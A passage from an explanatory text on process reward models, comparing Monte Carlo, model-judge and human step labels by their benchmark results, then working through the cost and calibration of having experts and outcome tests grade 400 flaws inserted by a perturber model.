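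Using a better model doesn't necessarily bring Monte Carlo labels closer to human ones. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used seven models to label the same human-annotated steps. The Monte Carlo labels matched the human ones between 61% and 67% of the time, and the largest model, at 63%, did worse than one about a twentieth of its size. When the researchers had another model discard any successful continuation that had explicitly corrected the step in question, the match rose to between 67% and 71%.

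Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied similar labels, based on 16 continuations per step, for problems with images. They argue that when only a few of the 16 succeed, the step is often wrong, so labelling it as correct harms training. They selected 10% of the solutions, favouring those that mixed right and wrong steps and whose "right" steps had high success rates. A verifier trained on this selection did as well as one trained on the full set.

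A perturber game can compare each flawed step with the original, as *SPC* does. If a model succeeds 60% of the time from the sound step and 30% from the flawed one, the change did harm, even though the usual rule would probably label both steps correct. The comparison controls for the problem's difficulty, but the result still depends partly on the model. If the model always notices and corrects the error, both success rates will be the same and the flaw will look harmless.

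### What verifiers learn from each kind of label

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on several kinds of label and compared them on two tests. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution, or accept the solution if it has none. In the best-of-8 test, the verifier chooses one of eight solutions, and the score is how often its choice has the right final answer.

| Labels | Solutions used for training | ProcessBench (F1) | Olympiad errors located | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
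|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, existing data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| A model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best result on ProcessBench with the least data. But they were on a different set of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because only the labels differ. In those rows, Monte Carlo labels did worse than labels from a model that read each step.

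The verifier trained on the new Monte Carlo data rejected more than half of the correct olympiad solutions. One likely reason is that the model used to generate the labels couldn't finish many hard problems, and so marked correct steps wrong. On easy school problems, the same verifier beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. The verifier trained on the older Monte Carlo data accepted nearly everything.

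Best-of-8 ranks them differently, with the new Monte Carlo labels slightly ahead of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, and this test doesn't penalise a verifier for choosing it. The differences are small, though, and none of the verifiers beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

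Each test also resembles one kind of label. ProcessBench uses human judgments of steps, which favours verifiers trained on such judgments. Best-of-8 counts right answers, as Monte Carlo labels do. Anyone grading these verifiers therefore has to decide, as in grading flaws, whether a faulty step matters when the answer is right.

Corrected Monte Carlo labels can do about as well as human ones. Ding and colleagues adjusted for the ability of the model by dividing its success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem:

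adjusted rate = success rate from the step / success rate from the start (at most 1)

Dividing a model's success rate from a step by its success rate from the start adjusts for the model's strength. A model that succeeds 30% of the time from the step and 40% from the start gets 0.75, as does a stronger model with rates of 60% and 80%. Ding and colleagues used this adjustment for the steps just before the first apparent error, where labels are least certain, and trained mainly on problems the model could often solve. Their best verifier scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. But it would raise many more false alarms on difficult work, because it accepted only 48% of correct olympiad solutions, compared with 87% for the verifier trained on human labels.

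Xie, Xu and colleagues' verifier scored 30.4 when trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 44.3 after they discarded the self-corrected continuations. They then retrained it repeatedly, each time replacing labels that differed sharply from its predictions, and the score reached 57.4.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by keeping a solution only if the model judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their released verifier scored 73.5 in Ding and colleagues' comparison, but that score can't be credited to the agreement rule alone, because the verifier was trained on 1.5 million solutions, nearly six times as much data as the verifier trained on human labels.

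Discarding disputed cases works when there are millions of solutions to choose from. In a perturber game, it would discourage subtle flaws, just as penalizing the perturber for bugs that break no test does.

Monte Carlo labels are cheap per step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that labelling nearly a million steps, with eight continuations each, took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is about $46,000, or less than 5 cents a step. Outcome tests with human readers cost far more, so a grader has to choose which flaws to test.

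### Grading 400 flaws

Suppose a perturber has inserted 400 flaws into documents such as the drug summary. Two experts grade every flaw. They see the sound and flawed versions side by side and separately say whether the change is a flaw, explain in one sentence what is wrong, and estimate how many more readers out of 100 would choose wrongly because of it. This estimate is in the same units as the result of an outcome test, so the grader can compare the two directly.

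If two experts each spend an assumed 20 minutes on a flaw at an assumed $120 per hour, grading costs $80 per flaw, or $32,000 for all 400. The grader then runs outcome tests on 40 of the flaws at $1,160 each, the price worked out earlier for 290 readers per version at an assumed $2 per decision. These tests cost $46,400, bringing the total to $78,400. Testing all 400 flaws would cost $464,000.

The grader shouldn't pick the 40 from the whole set at random, because only about four of them would come from the most serious tenth. It is better to sort the flaws by the experts' predictions and pick ten at random from each group. The results might look like this:

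| Experts' prediction (extra wrong choices per 100 readers) | Flaws | Tested | Average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 160 | 10 | 1 |
| About 5 | 120 | 10 | 2 |
| About 15 | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| About 30 | 40 | 10 | 16 |

In this example the experts ranked the groups correctly but exaggerated the harm. To correct their scale, the grader replaces each prediction with the average measured in its group, so a flaw with a prediction of 15 gets a grade of 9. To find the average for all 400, the grader weights each group by its size:

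(160 × 1 + 120 × 2 + 80 × 9 + 40 × 16) / 400 = 4.4

The experts' predictions average 7.5. A simple average of the 40 tests would give 7.0, because the sample contains a much larger share of serious flaws than the full set does.

The corrected scale is still rough. If the true effects within a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten tests has a margin of error of about 4 points. The sample can't separate the first two groups, though the difference between 2 and 9 is more convincing. The grader could merge the first two groups and give all 280 flaws in them a grade of about 1.4.

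The grader can combine a tested flaw's own result with its group's average, using the shrinking formula from earlier. With the same standard deviation, a flaw in the third group that measured 20 points would get a grade of about 16.

The correction assumes that experts make similar mistakes about every flaw in a group. But because experts read more carefully than most patients, they might underrate misleading framing while judging omissions well. The average correction would then be right for the group as a whole but wrong for both kinds of flaw. Before using the scale, the grader should compare predictions with results separately for omissions and framing, and run more of the next round's tests on whichever kind the experts predict badly. As with model readers, each round needs a new sample.

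### When the grades disagree

If the two experts disagree about whether a change is a flaw, a third can decide, as the lecturer did for the disputed programs. If they disagreed about a fifth of the flaws, as happened with the surgical sentences, 80 extra opinions at $40 each would cost $3,200. Some disputes will remain a matter of taste. For example, software maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. When the third expert is also unsure, neither the perturber nor the verifier should gain or lose points.

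If the experts disagree about where the flaw is but describe the same flaw, no action is needed. If their descriptions differ, the document may contain two flaws, one of which was there before the perturber changed the document. The grader should check the original, supposedly sound version for that flaw, because a verifier that reports a real flaw in the original shouldn't be penalized for a false alarm.

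When experts agree on the flaw but not on its severity, averaging their predictions is reasonable as long as they had the same reader and decision in mind. If one physician was thinking of patients with liver disease and another of healthy patients, the average wouldn't describe either group, so the grader should specify the mix of patients and ask again.

If experts predict serious harm and the outcome test finds none, the flaw may be latent. The grader should test the flaw again under realistic conditions in which the experts expect harm. If the second test also finds nothing, or if the experts can't name any such conditions, the grader should lower the grade. For a security flaw, one successful attack is enough to confirm the experts' view.

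The opposite result, harm from a change that experts consider harmless, could easily be chance. Even if all ten flaws tested in the lowest group were harmless, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one appeared to do significant harm. The grader should repeat the test with new readers. If the harm appears again, the experts should re-examine the change, since they may have missed a misleading order or an ambiguous phrase. If they still find the text accurate and fair, as they might with the added vaccine warning, the perturber should get no reward for the change.
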